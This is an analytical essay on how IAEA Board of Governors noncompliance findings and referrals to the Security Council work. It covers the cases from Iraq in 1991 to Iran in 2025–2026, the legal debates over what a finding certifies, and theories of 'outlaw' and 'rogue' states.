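# IAEA Noncompliance Findings, Security Council Action and the Treatment of States as Outlaws

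## How a safeguards case reaches the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Its inspectors visit reactors, enrichment plants and stores of uranium and plutonium in states that have agreed to admit them. When a state breaks that agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors (the Board), a body of 35 member states, can vote to find the state in noncompliance. It can also report the case to the United Nations Security Council (the Council), which has the power to impose sanctions and authorise force. The Board has found six states in noncompliance since 1991. Governments have cited these findings, or the Council resolutions that followed, when they sanctioned, threatened or bombed some of those states.

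The path from an inspector's visit to a Council resolution runs through several separate decisions, and a case can stop at any of them.

### The bargain behind the inspections

The duty to admit inspectors comes mostly from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA verify its compliance. In return, these states keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

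The bargain is openly unequal. The five nuclear-weapon states have no treaty duty to accept safeguards and allow inspections only under voluntary agreements. They are also the five permanent members of the Council, so each can veto any resolution responding to a safeguards violation. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and their agreements with the IAEA cover only particular items. Every noncompliance finding so far has concerned a non-nuclear-weapon state inside the treaty.

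Under Article III of the NPT, each of those states must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, declares the material and the design of the facilities that hold it, and lets inspectors check the declarations on site. Inspectors check whether the declarations are correct (the material is where the state reported it) and complete (the state has left nothing out). Completeness is much harder to establish. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspection department, explains in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, that detecting a clandestine plant usually takes intelligence capabilities that the IAEA lacks. Its analysts therefore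 also use satellite images, scientific publications and information from governments. A state can volunteer for an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, from uranium mines to waste stores. None of the eight states whose failures had come before the Board by 2020 had a protocol in force at the time.

Inspectors class a gap between a plant's records and their own observations as a discrepancy, which does not make a case by itself. If the gap involves a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, they treat it as a possible anomaly and report it to the Director General, who heads the IAEA's staff. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Refusing inspectors access is also an anomaly, as is a satellite picture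 that seems to show an undeclared nuclear facility. In all these situations, the state first gets a chance to explain.

### Article XII.C, step by step

If the explanation fails, the governing text is the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, which dates from 1956 and so is older than the NPT. Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out this sequence:

1. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General.
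2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board decides whether noncompliance has occurred.
4. The Board calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith".
5. The Board reports the noncompliance to all IAEA members, to the Council and to the UN General Assembly.

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* divides the article in much the same way and says the Board can take the last three steps together or one after another. The noncompliance finding is the Board's decision that noncompliance has occurred, and the referral is the Board's report to the Council.

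Inspectors and the Director General belong to the Secretariat, whose members may not take instructions from any government, but the Board consists of governments. The outgoing Board designates 13 of the 35 members for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a vote, elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms. A noncompliance finding needs only a simple majority of those present and voting, rather than the two thirds required for budget questions, and abstentions do not count as votes. Because no Board member has a veto, the Board can find a state in noncompliance and refer it to the Security Council over the objections of Russia, China or the United States, each of which can veto action in the Council.

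Article XII.C also has three penalties for a state that does not correct its conduct within a reasonable time. The Board may curtail or suspend assistance from the IAEA or its members, and may call for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference may suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. The drafters had in mind a state that depended on the IAEA for nuclear supplies, and the penalties have very little effect on a government that builds its own centrifuges. Heinonen therefore treats the report to the Council as the IAEA's main means of enforcement. No IAEA text, including the Statute and the model safeguards agreement, gives the Board power to permit the use of force.

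### Two other routes, and how much choice the Board has

Read literally, Article XII.C makes referral almost automatic, because it uses "shall" for every step through the referral itself. Safeguards agreements give the Board more discretion. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, if the Board finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons or other nuclear explosives, it "may" make the reports that Article XII.C provides for. It must also give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Paragraph 19 also requires less proof, since the Board can act when inspectors cannot rule out diversion, even if nobody has shown that it occurred.

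A case can also reach the Security Council without a finding of noncompliance, under Article III.B.4 of the Statute. If the IAEA's work raises questions "within the competence of the Security Council", the IAEA must notify the Council, which has the main responsibility for international peace and security.

The Board's record suggests that it has a great deal of discretion in handling safeguards cases. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) found that none of the cases had followed the direct route set out in the Statute. Directors General have tried to settle matters with the state before the Board met. The Board has sometimes asked for more inspections instead of deciding, and has sometimes kept a case from the Council even when noncompliance was clear. It reported Romania and Libya to the Council "for information purposes only", which signalled that it wanted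 no action, and the Council took none. IAEA members have never agreed on a definition of noncompliance.

In the latest Iranian case, the referral came almost fifteen months after the finding. On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a resolution that drew on all three provisions. The Board found that Iran was in noncompliance in the sense of Article XII.C, that the IAEA was not able to verify non-diversion, and that questions within the Council's competence had arisen, but it left the timing of the referral open. A year later, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026), it recalled the finding, regretted that Iran had not remedied matters, and again left the referral for later. The Board referred Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026. According to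 ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), 23 states voted for the referral, China, Russia and Niger voted against, eight abstained, and one could not vote because it had not paid its dues.

The sponsors of the September resolution (the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany) argued in a joint statement, the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the Statute obliged the Board to report Iran. Russia, China and Iran replied that the decision "lacks a legal basis", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The wording of Article XII.C favours the sponsors, but their own chronology gives them little support. It lists five consecutive occasions on which the Board could have reported Iran and did not, so governments have in practice treated the timing of a referral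 as their choice, whatever the Statute requires.

### What the Council can do with a referral

A referral puts a case before the Council but does not itself impose penalties. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) made this point about the September vote, which brought Iran no new sanctions. The Council can act only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and no permanent member votes against.

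The Security Council's coercive powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A noncompliance finding by the IAEA Board of Governors does not settle that question, and the Council can find a threat to the peace even if the IAEA never reported the state.

Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures to keep a situation from getting worse while it considers what else to do. In a nuclear case, that can mean telling a state to stop enriching uranium. Under Article 41, the Council can order measures short of armed force, which all UN members must then carry out. These sanctions can include cutting trade and financial links, closing transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic relations. If the Council considers that sanctions would be inadequate,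 or have proved so, Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces, including blockade. Because the UN has no army of its own, the Council in practice authorises willing states to act. Such an authorisation makes a use of force lawful when the Charter would otherwise forbid it, and only the Council can give one.

The Charter's other exception to its ban on force, self-defence, requires no prior decision by the Board or the Council. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. The state must immediately report its actions to the Council, in what is known as an Article 51 letter. It may cite the Board's findings in the letter as evidence of the danger it believes it faces, but in law the right has to rest on an armed attack. Lawyers have long disputed whether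 the right extends to an attack that has not yet begun.

### The findings so far

Counts of noncompliance cases vary with what the counter includes. In Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, the total is eight, because it takes in South Korea and Egypt, whose cases the Board closed after a single report each. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six. A second finding against Iran has since brought the list to seven:

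- **Iraq, 1991:** a secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War.
- **Romania, 1992:** a small plutonium experiment under the fallen Ceaușescu government; reported for information only.
- **North Korea, 1993:** refusal to let inspectors into two sites that they suspected of holding nuclear waste.
- **Libya, 2004:** a clandestine weapons programme that Libya had already disclosed and renounced; reported for information only.
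- **Iran, 2005:** years of undeclared nuclear work; the referral followed in February 2006.
- **Syria, 2011:** a reactor built in secret; finding and referral came together in June.
- **Iran, 2025:** failure to cooperate over uranium traces at undeclared sites; the referral followed in September 2026.

A finding need not be permanent, although Article XII.C has no step for closing a case. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear* (2026) reports that the Board voted unanimously to close Syria's case on 9 September 2026, the same day it referred Iran, after the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's opened the sites to inspectors.

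None of the seven decisions permitted anyone to use force, and none imposed Council sanctions. Did they nevertheless make later coercion easier to justify?

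## What a noncompliance finding certifies

A government that cites a noncompliance finding when it sanctions or attacks another state relies on the Board's authority, so it matters what the Board has certified. No finding proves that a state has a secret weapons programme, but Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, warns that people can mistake a finding for such proof.

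The term "noncompliance" comes from the IAEA Statute and appears in neither the NPT nor the model safeguards agreement. It has no agreed definition. The closest is an entry in the IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary, which has no legal force and covers any violation by a state of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. Read literally, that includes sending a report a week late, but nobody applies it so strictly. In practice, a violation of a safeguards agreement is noncompliance if the Board decides to call it that. The Board judges each case separately, and its majority sets the threshold.

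Most safeguards failures never lead to a noncompliance finding. Inspectors resolve late reports and mistakes in nuclear material accounts with the states concerned. David Fischer and Paul Szasz, whose 1985 book Findlay quotes, described an informal understanding that the inspectors or the Director General would deal with trivial deviations themselves, so long as these did not look like part of a scheme to divert nuclear material.

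Diversion is the use of nuclear material for a forbidden purpose, which under the NPT means a nuclear explosive. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, argues in *IAEA safeguards* (2022) that the term covers material a state never declared as well as material it removes from a declared plant, since otherwise a state could escape the ban on weapons by not declaring its material. Diversion is the clearest kind of noncompliance, but the Board can also find a state in noncompliance for shutting out inspectors, even if nobody knows whether it diverted anything.

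Noncompliance with a safeguards agreement is a separate matter from a breach of the NPT. A safeguards agreement binds a state and the IAEA to each other, while the NPT binds states to each other, and lawyers disagree about whether violating the agreement automatically violates the treaty. A noncompliance finding can also be correct even if the state has no weapons programme. Under the model agreement, inspectors look for diversion to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", so the IAEA does not have to prove what the material was for.

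### Inspectors' facts and governments' verdict

Until 2003 the Secretariat itself used the word "non-compliance". Hans Blix used it as Director General when he reported on Iraq, Romania and North Korea, and the Board agreed. Iran was a harder case because governments disagreed about what should follow. The United States pressed Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, to use the word in his first report on Iran, which would have helped Washington get the case to the Security Council. ElBaradei declined, and later that year wrote of "breaches". The IAEA's lawyers had advised him that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing, and that he could choose whether and when to report, and in which words. Findlay found that the Secretariat avoided the term from then on. None of the fifteen reports it sent the Board on Syria used it.

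The choice of word matters because only "non-compliance" appears in Article XII.C, where it triggers the duty to report to the Security Council. ElBaradei explained that he avoided the term because he did not want to prejudice the Board. Findlay adds that a Director General who accused a state of non-compliance and then lost the Board's vote would damage the inspectors' credibility.

Australia's delegation thought the reticence was itself political. Carlson's 2009 article *Defining Noncompliance* likewise holds that inspectors should decide whether the facts amount to noncompliance and tell the Board so plainly. Findlay prefers the newer practice because it leaves the accusation to the governments that have to answer for it. But that practice later allowed Iran to argue that the Board had no legal basis for reporting it to the Council in 2006, since the inspectors had never concluded that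 there was noncompliance. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* answers that the Director General had not used the word about Libya either, even though Libya had admitted to a weapons programme.

The division of labour between the Director General and the Board held in 2025. That June, Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, told the Board in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three locations, had given answers that were not technically credible, and had tried to "sanitize" the sites. He did not call this noncompliance, but the Board did later that week.

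### The resolution of 12 June 2025

The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). Saudi Gazette reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against and that two of the 35 members did not vote. The majority was thin but broader than the one against Syria in 2011, when 17 members voted in favour. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists South Korea, which had avoided a noncompliance finding two decades earlier, among the states in favour.

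When it voted, the Board had the comprehensive assessment it had requested in November 2024, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), which Grossi delivered on 31 May 2025. The resolution, which the IAEA made public the same day as the vote, contains three distinct findings.

In paragraph 3, the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations constituted "non-compliance". The Board did not find that Iran had diverted material or was working on a weapon.

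Much of the nuclear work behind the complaint was old. Inspectors had concluded that the undeclared sites belonged to a "structured programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The complaint also covers a quantity of uranium that Iran could not account for, which goes back to metal-production experiments between 1995 and 2000. The complaint dates from 2019 because the IAEA paused its investigation of Iran's past work while the 2015 nuclear deal was in effect and drew up new questions in 2018 and 2019, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington.

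Responding to the Director General's report, Iran said the allegations concerned "a few undeclared activities and locations relating to the past decades" (Eghtesad Online, 2025). That fairly describes most of the nuclear work, but it does not answer the finding, which is about Iran's conduct since 2019. Some of the activity at issue was also more recent. The IAEA concluded that Iran had kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at the Turquzabad site from 2009 until 2018 and had then moved it. Inspectors still do not know where it went.

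Paragraph 3 does not mention Iran's stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which alarmed governments more than any trace of old work. In the preamble, the Board noted Grossi's "serious concern" about how fast Iran was accumulating the material, but it based no finding on this. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* points out that Grossi's assessment also found "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured programme. The Board left that out of the resolution, so anyone who cites the resolution alone will miss the inspectors' view of what Iran was doing at the time.

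In paragraph 4, the Board found that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that Iran has diverted no nuclear material to weapons. This finding concerns what inspectors know. The Board did not determine what had become of the missing material. According to the preamble, Iran may have used it up, mixed it with declared material, or still have it outside safeguards.

In paragraph 5, the Board found that Grossi's inability to give an assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful had raised questions within the Security Council's competence. It did not find a threat to the peace. The lack of an assurance is less unusual than it sounds. Ford's (2012) *IAEA Legal Standards* reprints an exchange in which Andreas Persbo, a verification specialist, pointed out that the IAEA could not rule out undeclared material in more than 50 other states either. Iran differed in 2025 because it had failed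 for years to answer specific questions.

The Board made these findings but put off acting on them. In paragraph 6 it described a report to the Council as "required" but promised to "address the timing and content" of that report later, wording it had also used in its 2005 resolution on Iran. In paragraph 10 it called on Iran to remedy its noncompliance urgently but set no deadline. In paragraph 11 it stressed its support for a diplomatic solution, including the talks then under way between the United States and Iran. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the Board adopted the resolution. A government could quote paragraphs 3 to 5 to defend the use of force, but it would have to omit the Board's support for diplomacy in paragraph 11.

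### How much choice the Board should have

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's inspection department from before the Iranian case until 2005, wants to give the Board much less discretion. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, he proposes that any report the Director General sends to the Board about a single state, outside the annual safeguards review, should count as a report of noncompliance unless it explicitly states otherwise. The Board could still mark mild cases "for information purposes only" when it passed them to the Council.

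Goldschmidt's main reason is consistency. If the Board excuses some states for failures that it condemns in others, the condemned states can dismiss the process as selective, as Iran has tried to do. Failures that last for years, or that a state conceals, cannot plausibly be bookkeeping errors. A report to the Security Council does not necessarily harm the state. After the Board reported Libya in 2004, the United States lifted sanctions on it, and by 2008 Libya had a seat on the Council.

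One objection is that the Secretariat would hide awkward cases in its annual review, whose full text only member states receive. Goldschmidt doubts this, because inspectors would be ruined if a case they had played down turned out to be a weapons programme. Findlay objects more simply that a Director General who wanted to avoid the label could always add the sentence stating otherwise, which would leave everything as before. The Libyan example is also weaker than it looks, because Libya had already renounced its programme in a deal with two permanent members of the Council, and the Board cannot control what the Council does with a report "for information".

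Carlson defends the Board's discretion but wants it to follow known factors. If every breach went to the Council, the word would lose its force, and the Council would receive cases that have nothing to do with peace and security. Carlson would have the Board ask whether a breach has actual or potential significance for the spread of nuclear weapons, and lists these considerations:

- whether the state diverted material to weapons, or to unknown purposes that could include weapons;
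- whether undeclared work involved enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and on what scale;
- whether the breaches form a pattern that could belong to a weapons effort;
- whether the state is obstructing inspectors so that they cannot rule out diversion;
- the state's overall record on safeguards and non-proliferation.

The standard of proof matters as much as the list. Carlson argues that inspectors will almost never catch a state with a bomb or its parts, because a state facing exposure would sooner refuse access and argue about the refusal, so requiring proof beyond doubt would make the system useless. Carlson settles on the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding, under which the Board must have enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not. Once inspectors show that a state failed to declare something significant, and that its purpose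 was not clearly peaceful, the burden shifts to the state to prove that the purpose was peaceful.

The Board has been willing to act without certainty. In 2011 the Secretariat said only that a building in the Syrian desert was "very likely a nuclear reactor", and the Board found noncompliance on that basis. Some former officials said this was new for the IAEA.

In Carlson's scheme, however, the balance of probabilities applies only to diversion. The Board can find noncompliance solely because a state refuses to cooperate, without forming any view about diversion. The 2025 finding against Iran was based on refusal to cooperate, so it does not certify even that Iran had probably diverted something. The burden shifted to the state can also be impossible to meet. A state that consumed or lost its material decades ago may have no records to prove it, and inspectors cannot easily tell it from a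 state that is hiding material. Under paragraph 19 the Board must hear the state's reassurances, but this helps only a little.

Carlson and the IAEA's own lawyers disagree about whether the Board must report a state to the Council after finding it in noncompliance. The lawyers concluded in 2003 that the Board has discretion. Carlson replies that the negotiators of paragraph 19 wrote "may" to let the Board act on suspicion, not to let it withhold a finding from the Council. The negotiating history supports Carlson's reading, but the Board has followed the lawyers' interpretation.

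Daniel Joyner, an international lawyer, attacks the weight that governments put on a finding in the first place. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?*, an excerpt from Joyner's 2011 book, makes two claims. (A CSA is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind that the NPT requires.)

Joyner denies that a finding establishes a material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to release the other side from an agreement. The IAEA is a party to the safeguards agreement, and international law does not let one party judge the other. The Statute sends legal disputes to the International Court of Justice. A finding can also rest on technical lapses in accounting. Joyner therefore treats a finding as a preliminary technical determination that opens a diplomatic process.

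Joyner claims that noncompliance does not violate the NPT either. On this reading, Article III obliges a state only to conclude a safeguards agreement. A duty to obey the agreement would add nothing, because international law already requires states to keep their treaties.

Carlson disagrees on both points. Carlson argues that noncompliance must mean a material breach, because otherwise the Statute would not require it to be reported to the Security Council, the body responsible for international peace. In Carlson's view, a state that fails to comply also violates Article III of the NPT, in which it undertook to "accept safeguards" and not merely to sign a safeguards agreement.

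Carlson's reading of Article III is more persuasive than Joyner's. Joyner reads the article as requiring a state only to conclude a safeguards agreement. That is hard to reconcile with his concession that a state would breach the article if a court found that it had materially breached its agreement. Christopher Ford, a former US arms-control official, raised a similar objection to Joyner's related view that inspectors may check only what a state declares. Ford argued that this view would mean Iran was never in noncompliance while it was secretly working on enrichment.

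Joyner is more persuasive about the Board. The Statute does not make it a court, and Carlson's inference from the duty to report does not fit a Board that has reported two states for information only and took almost fifteen months to report Iran. The dispute matters less than it seems for a government that wants to use force, because even if every finding established a material breach, it would release only the IAEA from the safeguards agreement.

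### South Korea and Egypt

In August 2004 South Korea told the Secretariat that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. They had made about 200 milligrams, less than a hundred-thousandth of the amount the IAEA counts as significant. Inspectors then learned that scientists had irradiated 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in the early 1980s and studied how to separate the plutonium, and that a chemical enrichment experiment had begun in 1979. The government said it had not known of or authorised any of this. ElBaradei reported "failures" that were "a matter of serious concern". The Board's chair repeated the phrase in a summary, noted that the quantities were not significant, and welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The Board did not adopt a resolution or report the case to the Security Council.

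Egypt's case began when inspectors noticed articles in scientific journals about nuclear work that Egypt had never declared. The undeclared material included 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, some uranium metal and thorium, and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Between 1990 and 2003, Egyptian scientists had also irradiated small uranium and thorium targets and dissolved them in laboratories that inspectors did not know about. Egypt said that it had misunderstood its obligations. In February 2005 ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, called the repeated failures "a matter of concern", and the Board again responded with only a chair's summary.

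Goldschmidt calls both decisions "unfortunate precedents" and considers both states clearly in noncompliance. Carlson defends the outcomes with a table of factors, given here with the Board's decisions added:

| Factor | Romania | Iraq | North Korea | Libya | Iran (to 2009) | South Korea | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion, or signs of a weapons purpose | yes | yes | yes | yes | under investigation | no | no |
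| Nuclear work that could serve a weapons programme | planned | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Fissile material produced without declaration | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, but nothing separated |
| Plans to scale up production | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Obstruction of inspectors | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| **Board found noncompliance** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

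The two factors closest to observable conduct do not separate the cases. All seven states have a "yes" for undeclared production, and Romania and Libya have the same "no" for obstruction as South Korea and Egypt. South Korea's "no" is also generous, since Goldschmidt notes that the country turned down requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003 and had earlier denied separating plutonium. Carlson's obstruction row seems to concern mainly what a state did after inspectors detected a breach, and South Korea did cooperate at that stage.

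The rows that distinguish the cases are those on weapons purpose, weapons-related elements and plans to scale up, and all three depend on a judgement of intent. Someone who already thinks that South Korea was harmless will fill them in accordingly. The table's origins also give reason to suspect bias. Carlson traces the factors to suggestions that Australia made during the Board's debates on South Korea and Egypt, when Australia was arguing that South Korea should not face a finding. But Australia had circulated a paper on noncompliance in November 2003, before South Korea's disclosure, so it did not take up the subject for South Korea's benefit.

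Even so, the table records a real difference. Goldschmidt, the sternest critic of the two decisions, accepts that neither case showed signs of military involvement or a systematic effort to evade safeguards. The factors also fit the later findings against Syria, which had built a reactor in secret and then stonewalled, and against Iran in 2025. But these were easy tests of the factors, since both governments had few friends among the states that proposed the resolutions.

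The factors cannot explain why the Board did not make even a mild finding. It could have found South Korea and Egypt in noncompliance, praised them for putting matters right and told the Council "for information purposes only", as it had done with Libya months before South Korea's disclosure. Politics explains this better. Findlay describes officials in Washington who did not want a key ally treated like Iran, and South Korean diplomats who lobbied against any comparison with North Korea. South Korea was also then a party to the talks on North Korea's weapons. Egypt later benefited from the South Korean precedent.

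The two cases also affect how people read the Board's findings. When the Board spares states whose motives look innocent, governments can reasonably take a finding as a sign that it suspects worse, even if the text accuses the state only of failing to cooperate, as it did with Iran in 2025.

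## What it means to treat a state as an outlaw

If governments take a noncompliance finding as a sign of something worse than its text describes, they may start treating the state as more than a rule-breaker and deal with it differently in matters unrelated to inspections.

A state that breaks an agreement must stop the breach and repair the damage, but it keeps all its other rights in the meantime. Under Article XII.C, the Board likewise tells the state to put matters right and can close the case once it has, as it did with Syria. An outlaw state is one that other governments treat as having lost something an ordinary rule-breaker keeps. That may be equal standing, which a UN resolution quoted in *Stratificatory differentiation as a constitutive principle of the international system* defines as equal rights and duties and equal membership of the international community. It may also be the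 presumption of good faith, so that foreign officials assume every denial is a lie, or, in the extreme case, protection from force.

Safeguards practice already departs somewhat from the presumption of good faith. Carlson's scheme, for instance, can require a state to prove its innocence, but only over the material in question. A government goes much further when it also assumes the worst about the state's satellites, its diplomats and its next offer to negotiate.

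No treaty provides for outlaw status in this sense. The UN Charter bans force against "any state", and a state does not lose that protection by breaking the law. The Charter does contain one outdated set of clauses that relaxed the rules for action against the defeated enemies of the Second World War. Those clauses applied to states because of whom they had fought, and in 2005 UN members resolved to delete them. So calling a state an outlaw describes how others treat it, and the theories differ mainly over who can start that treatment.

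### Great Powers, philosophers and the "rogue state"

In *Great powers and outlaw states*, the international lawyer Gerry Simpson (2004) traces the practice of treating states as outlaws back to the early nineteenth century. He argues that international law has always combined the formal equality of states with two kinds of legal hierarchy. A blog review, also titled *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2008), describes the three kinds of equality he distinguishes. States can be equal before a court. They can be equal in lawmaking, so that each is bound only by rules it accepts and none has more say than another. They can also be equally free to choose their own political system, which Simpson calls existential equality.

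The privileges of the Great Powers, such as the veto, limit other states' equality in lawmaking. Simpson calls this "legalised hegemony". *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (Simpson 2012) repeats the original definition, under which lesser states recognise the elite's superior status as a political fact. Outlawry limits existential equality. In the nineteenth century, European governments asked whether a non-European state was "civilised", which generally meant whether it granted certain rights to foreigners. States that fell short had to accept unequal treaties and foreign courts on their own soil. The founders of the UN rejected such tests of membership, and the Nuremberg trials blamed individual Germans, not Germany, for the war. Simpson thinks the older practice returned in the 1990s. The UN's International Law Commission considered a category of "state crime" and formally rejected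 it, but the Security Council's sanctions on Iraq worked much like a criminal penalty.

In Simpson's account, the modern outlaw is more like a convict on parole than a medieval outlaw, who was cast out of society. It is constantly monitored and occasionally subjected to violence. The comparison fits nuclear cases well, because a state under suspicion faces more inspections, and any refusal becomes a new offence.

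On this account, the Great Powers confer outlaw status by acting together and through institutions. The objection in the blog review is that they have seldom acted together, and that critics accuse Russia and China, both permanent members of the Council, of the same vices as the outlaws. The objection has grown stronger since 2008, because Russia and China broke with the other Great Powers and voted against both the 2025 finding on Iran and the 2026 referral.

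*The Law of Peoples*, by the philosopher John Rawls (1999), argues that a state becomes an outlaw by its own conduct. A society can be a "member in good standing" without being liberal, but it must have no aggressive aims, respect basic human rights, and have a legal system that its officials sincerely believe serves the common good. Outlaw states, one of Rawls's five types of society, refuse to comply with a reasonable law among peoples and think that the chance of advancing their interests is reason enough to go to war. In Rawls's account, other peoples need not tolerate outlaw states, may impose sanctions on them, and may intervene if their human rights abuses are grave. They may go to war in self-defence only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that an outlaw state seriously endangers their safety.

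Under Rawls's theory, a state can be an outlaw without anyone declaring it one, which is both the theory's attraction and its weakness. Rawls names no tribunal to decide which states are outlaws, so a government that wants to use force judges its own case, limited only by the words "sincerely and reasonably". A noncompliance finding would not settle whether a state is an outlaw. Hiding uranium from inspectors is some evidence of aggressive aims, but a frightened state might do it too, and the finding does not cover how the government treats its own people.

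American officials have tended to use the term "rogue state". Elizabeth Saunders (2006), in *Setting Boundaries*, found one use of it in the records of the US Congress in 1987 and 77 in 1999. The usual criteria were support for terrorism and the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction, and the states usually named were Iran, Iraq, Libya, Cuba and North Korea. The State Department dropped the term in June 2000 in favour of "states of concern", but the next administration soon brought it back. US officials still wrote of a "rogue regime" in their letter to the Council on the strikes of June 2025.

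Saunders asks what group these states have been excluded from and who wrote its membership rules. All states belong to the international system, but an international society is a smaller group that shares certain ideas, and there can be several such societies with different ideas. A powerful state can promote its own ideas as the rules of membership, but it cannot make everyone accept them. Saunders calls this limit on how far an idea spreads "bounded intersubjectivity". Washington could treat Iran as an outcast, for example, but its allies in the European Union consistently rejected the rogue label and kept up trade and talks with Iran. When Congress passed laws in 1996 that threatened foreign investors in Cuba, Iran and Libya, they caused a transatlantic trade dispute, and the president ended up waiving the penalties.

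Roele (2012), in *We Have Not Seen the Last of the Rogue State*, argues that governments that see themselves as members of a community do not identify with a state they regard as outside it, so they are less likely to object when someone overrides its sovereignty. Roele also thinks that states can be designated as rogues only because the Security Council's permanent members hold an unequal position. If states really were equal, none would have the standing to designate another as a rogue.

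### Stigma needs an audience

The theories so far concentrate on whoever applies the label, while Adler-Nissen's *Stigma Management in International Relations* (2014) gives equal weight to the state that receives it. Drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman, Adler-Nissen argues that states build international society partly by stigmatising those that violate its norms, and that stigmatised states can resist. Some accept the verdict and reform, as West Germany did after 1945. Others deny that it applies to them. A few, such as Cuba, treat it as a badge of honour and may win sympathisers.

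A label works only if enough others accept it. *Stigmatisation in international relations*, a thesis on Russia and the West, divides stigmatisation into stereotyping, labelling, separation and loss of status. A Board vote can at most supply the label. Governments have to separate the state by closing embassies, cutting trade or refusing to talk, and many may decline.

Michal Smetana's book *Nuclear Deviance* (2020) applies the sociology of deviance to nuclear weapons, using Iran, North Korea and India as cases. Sociologists in this tradition hold that an act is deviant only if others disapprove of it, so the same conduct can ruin one state's reputation but not another's. India is harder to classify because it built a bomb without breaking the NPT.

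### Does a finding create the status?

The best evidence that formal findings can change whether other states see a country as an outlaw comes from Iran. US governments had been presenting Iran as a criminal state since the 1980s. According to *Enforcing the Laws of Anarchical Society* (Erästö 2013), a doctoral thesis on the Security Council's handling of the case, most of the world did not share that image until the IAEA Board of Governors and the Council had defined Iran's conduct as contrary to international law.

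A finding can also start a history of defiance, because it can lead to the first demand that a state ignores. Simpson (2016), in *The End of the End of History*, takes up Roele's suggestion that states are now marked out as deviant more for seeming incorrigible than for being illiberal. Simpson thinks the interventions in Serbia, Iraq and Libya owed less to how those countries were governed than to impatience with governments that repeatedly ignored Council resolutions.

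A noncompliance finding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to be treated as an outlaw. Romania was found noncompliant in 1992 and Libya in 2004, but neither became an outlaw as a result, and Libya's standing improved. Cuba was on the American list of rogues without any finding against it.

Perhaps, then, the Board, which is supposed to judge nuclear accounts, only records a status that powerful states have already assigned. Of the six states it has found in noncompliance, all but Romania (Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria) were on the US government's list of state sponsors of terrorism at the time. Saunders cites research that traces the idea of the rogue state to that list. South Korea and Egypt, which escaped findings, were both American partners.

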